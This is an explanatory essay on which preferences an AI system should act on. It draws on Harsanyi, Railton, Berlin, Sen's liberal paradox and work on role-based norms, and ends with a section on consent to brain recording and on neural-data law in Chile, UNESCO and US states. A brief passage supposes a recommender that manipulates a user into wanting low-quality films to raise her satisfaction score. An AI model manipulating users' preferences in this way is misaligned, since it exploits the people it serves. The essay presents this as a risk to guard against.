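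The usual objection to following a group's preference is that it overrides minority tastes. In the flat, three people prefer thrillers and two prefer documentaries. If they took a majority vote every Friday, they would watch thrillers on all 50 Fridays of the year, allowing for two weeks' holiday. The two people in the minority would never get their choice, even though everyone had followed the rules. Taking turns in proportion to numbers would give 30 evenings of thrillers and 20 of documentaries. Being fair to the group therefore doesn't have to mean doing what most of its members want each time.

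Mill feared that people who constantly ask what is usual for someone in their position eventually stop having inclinations of their own. A system that tells Ruth what people like her enjoy could have this effect without forbidding anything. It could reduce the pressure by letting her rate a film before it shows her friends' opinions. But seeing other people's opinions sometimes helps. The Saudi men had been conforming to a view they wrongly thought other men held, and learning the real figures gave some of them the confidence to act on their own view.

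It also matters who defines the group. Li describes research with historically disadvantaged communities in the United States, whose members proposed different rules for AI systems than the developers had, partly because of their experience of oppression. Averaging their views with those of the general population would have hidden this difference. Asking each community to set its own rules preserves the difference better, though Li notes that this puts the work on the people affected and favours communities that already have the organisations to do it.

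### What she would want if she knew more

Many philosophers think that neither Ruth's statement nor her brain response is the right standard, because both may rest on ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's actual preferences from her *true preferences*, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing. He also thought society should ignore antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism or envy.

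This view is attractive because it explains why some preferences deserve less weight without appealing to anyone else's taste. A person who reaches for a glass of petrol, believing it is gin, doesn't want to drink petrol. The view also covers people who have adapted to bad circumstances. Li cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people with few opportunities may shape their wishes to fit what they can get. Someone whose family never let her study may say she has no interest in it, and a system that acted on that answer would help keep her from studying.

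Taken literally, though, full information produces odd results. If Ruth knew everything about a murder mystery, she would know who did it and might no longer want to watch. The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by considering what a fully informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to want, given that the actual Ruth does not know the ending. Railton's example is a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

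Lonnie's case is easy because the missing fact is medical and he would accept it at once. In harder cases, somebody has to decide which facts matter and how vividly the person should imagine them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a vivid awareness of what goes on inside the human body might put a person off eating in company, but it seems wrong to conclude that she doesn't really like dinner parties. People who agree on the facts might still disagree about a viewer who loses interest in action films after a detailed lecture on how stunt performers get injured. Some might say she still really likes the films, while others might think she has learned something important.

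In a 1958 lecture, Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what actual people say, and even punish them for saying it. On a smaller scale, a company that believes informed users would value its premium service may treat every refusal as a sign of ignorance.

The natural reply is to let the person check the claim. If the system thinks Ruth is missing something, it can tell her and see whether she changes her mind. This replaces an imagined preference with a stated one, and it keeps the operator from deceiving her as long as she can also get information from elsewhere. It doesn't help Helen while she is unconscious. It also doesn't entirely remove the operator's influence over Ruth, because a system that selects ten true facts from a thousand can push her in almost any direction.

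### Are preferences the wrong target?

All four answers depend on the assumption that an AI system should find the right preference and satisfy it, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenged in 2024. In Li's summary, they argue that developers have treated preferences as if they represented values, when preferences may be superficial or fleeting and reveal little about why a person holds them. They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects could agree on. A hospital system, for example, would follow norms of care and honesty, much as a nurse does, and would not be meant to suit every other setting.

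This explains some judgements that preference theories handle badly. A good accountant does not help a client hide income, even if the client has thought about it carefully and still wants to. We can see why without finding a deeper preference for honesty in the client.

Li describes related work that would have systems learn people's reasons along with their rankings. If a system learns that Ruth prefers answer A because it admits what the writer doesn't know, the system can apply that reason to other answers, and other people can question the reason. Learning reasons may also expose preferences that come from addiction, manipulation or one person's power over another.

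Kanwal and Tran object to using preferences as the target for a different reason, which is that preferences change. They review research showing that people's wants vary with age, hunger and circumstances, and that choosing something can itself make a person like it more. A system that talks to someone every day will therefore help form the preferences it is trying to satisfy. Suppose a service can please Ruth by finding films that suit her, or by showing her so many low-quality thrillers that she comes to want them. Both raise her satisfaction score. Kanwal and Tran would judge the system partly by how it changes her preferences over time, including whether she endorses the changes on reflection and whether manipulation caused them.

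These proposals do not settle the authority question. People disagree about norms as well as films, and someone must decide who takes part in agreeing on the norms. A system that shapes what Ruth wants could also shape what she endorses on reflection. Under many sensible norms, an assistant should do what its client asks within certain limits, so Ruth's preference still counts. Norms seem more useful for setting those limits than for choosing her next film.

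### Two readers and one book

Many people would compromise by giving each person the final say over private matters and the group the final say over shared ones. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that this compromise can conflict with another plausible idea, that a group should not choose an outcome if everyone prefers a different one.

Sen's example has two people, whom he called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The possible outcomes are that Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

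| Reader | Likes best | Comes second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer the book himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more.

Under the compromise, each man decides what he himself reads. Prude chooses between "Prude reads it" and "nobody reads it", and he prefers nobody. Lewd chooses between "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it", and he prefers to read it. Lewd therefore gets the book, but both men would rather Prude had it. If the group acts on this unanimous preference, Prude must read a book he doesn't want to read and loses his say over his own reading. Every outcome violates either one man's right or the preference they share.

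Sen proved that this is a general problem. If a procedure must be able to pick a best option whatever rankings people hold, it cannot both respect unanimous preferences and give each of at least two people the final say over even one pair of options. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's result does not require the group to produce a full ranking.

Suppose the two men share an AI assistant that decides who gets the book. An assistant built to satisfy as many preferences as possible would give it to Prude. One that respected each man's control over his own reading would give it to Lewd, even though both men would prefer that Prude have it.

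Prude and Lewd could try to solve the problem with a deal in which Prude agrees to read the book if Lewd agrees not to. Both would prefer that outcome, but someone would have to watch Prude read, because once he has the book he would rather leave it shut. Sen found such enforcement alarming, and he doubted that a person who cared about liberty would offer the deal at all.

Another solution is to discount preferences about other people's private lives. Neither Lewd's wish to see Prude squirm nor Prude's wish to protect Lewd would then count. Sen suggested a gentler version in 1976, in which people may decide that some of their own preferences should not count. Prude can wish that Lewd read something else but accept that Lewd's reading is none of his business. If at least one person respects other people's rights in this way, the conflict disappears. Robert Nozick proposed in 1974 that rights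 should first remove certain options from the group's agenda, and the group should then choose among the rest.

The compromise therefore survives if its defenders sometimes allow an outcome that everybody likes less, on the grounds that the shared wish depends on meddling. This means an AI system cannot simply add up everything its users want. It has to identify what each preference is about and leave out those that concern somebody else's private choices.

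What counts as private is harder to settle than Sen's example suggests. Few people today would say that a man's reading is anyone else's affair, but in Saudi Arabia many people treated a wife's job as her husband's decision. The survey of young men was good news for women who wanted to work, since 82% supported them. But if a woman's job is her own affair, a figure of 12% should have made no difference. A system that learned what counts as private from that society's behaviour would also have learned the custom of guardianship. Developers cannot get the boundary of the private from preference data alone, because people's preferences about where to draw it are part of the dispute.

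### Agreeing to an unknown disclosure

Ruth's thoughts would be private on almost any view, so consent to brain recording is especially important. Such consent is also harder to give than most kinds. Ruth knows roughly what is in her diary when she lends it to someone, but a service that records her brain may find out something she doesn't know herself, so she can't weigh the risk in advance. The volunteers in Helsinki gave informed consent and could leave at any time, but nobody could have told them beforehand which of their reactions would differ from their answers.

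Better classifiers can also extract new information from an old recording. A service may collect EEG to learn whether Ruth likes a film, keep the file for ten years and then check it for signs of depression or sexual interest. Her agreement to the recording does not meaningfully cover those uses. It would be better to ask her about each kind of inference separately, and to let her have the raw data deleted once the service has what it needs.

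A service also has to decide whether to tell her the result. Some people would want to know that their brain responds to faces they say they dislike. Others would find it disturbing, and the finding might not even be true of them, since the Helsinki effect was so weak. A service could ask beforehand whether she wants to hear such findings, and should present them as guesses. Acting on a finding without telling her is the worst option, because she then cannot correct the guess or disown the desire.

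### Rules on neural data

Chile has gone furthest in protecting brain data through the courts. Since 2021, its constitution has required the law to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator, bought an EEG headset from Emotiv, an American company, which stored his recordings on its servers. He took the company to court, and in August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered it to delete the recordings and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The court also held that using such data for research requires a person's express consent to that purpose, and that accepting a product's general terms is not enough. The judgement is final, but court decisions in Chile formally bind only the parties to the case.

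UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, which is not legally binding. It calls for informed consent and the protection of mental privacy. It also covers non-neural data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements.

In the United States, at least four states have added neural data to their privacy laws:

| State | In force since | Data covered | Main protection |
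|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of the nervous system that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone | Consent before use |
| California | January 2025 | Measurements of the nervous system, but not inferences from other information | A right to limit some uses |
| Montana | October 2025 | Measurements of the nervous system, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation | Express consent |
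| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord only | Consent before use |

Whether the rules on neural data cover a service like Ruth's depends on the definitions. In Colorado, a company that used her recordings only to guess her taste in films, and never to identify her, could argue that the rules do not apply. In California and Montana, a service that inferred the same preference from her mouse movements would fall outside the definitions, though other privacy rules might still cover it.
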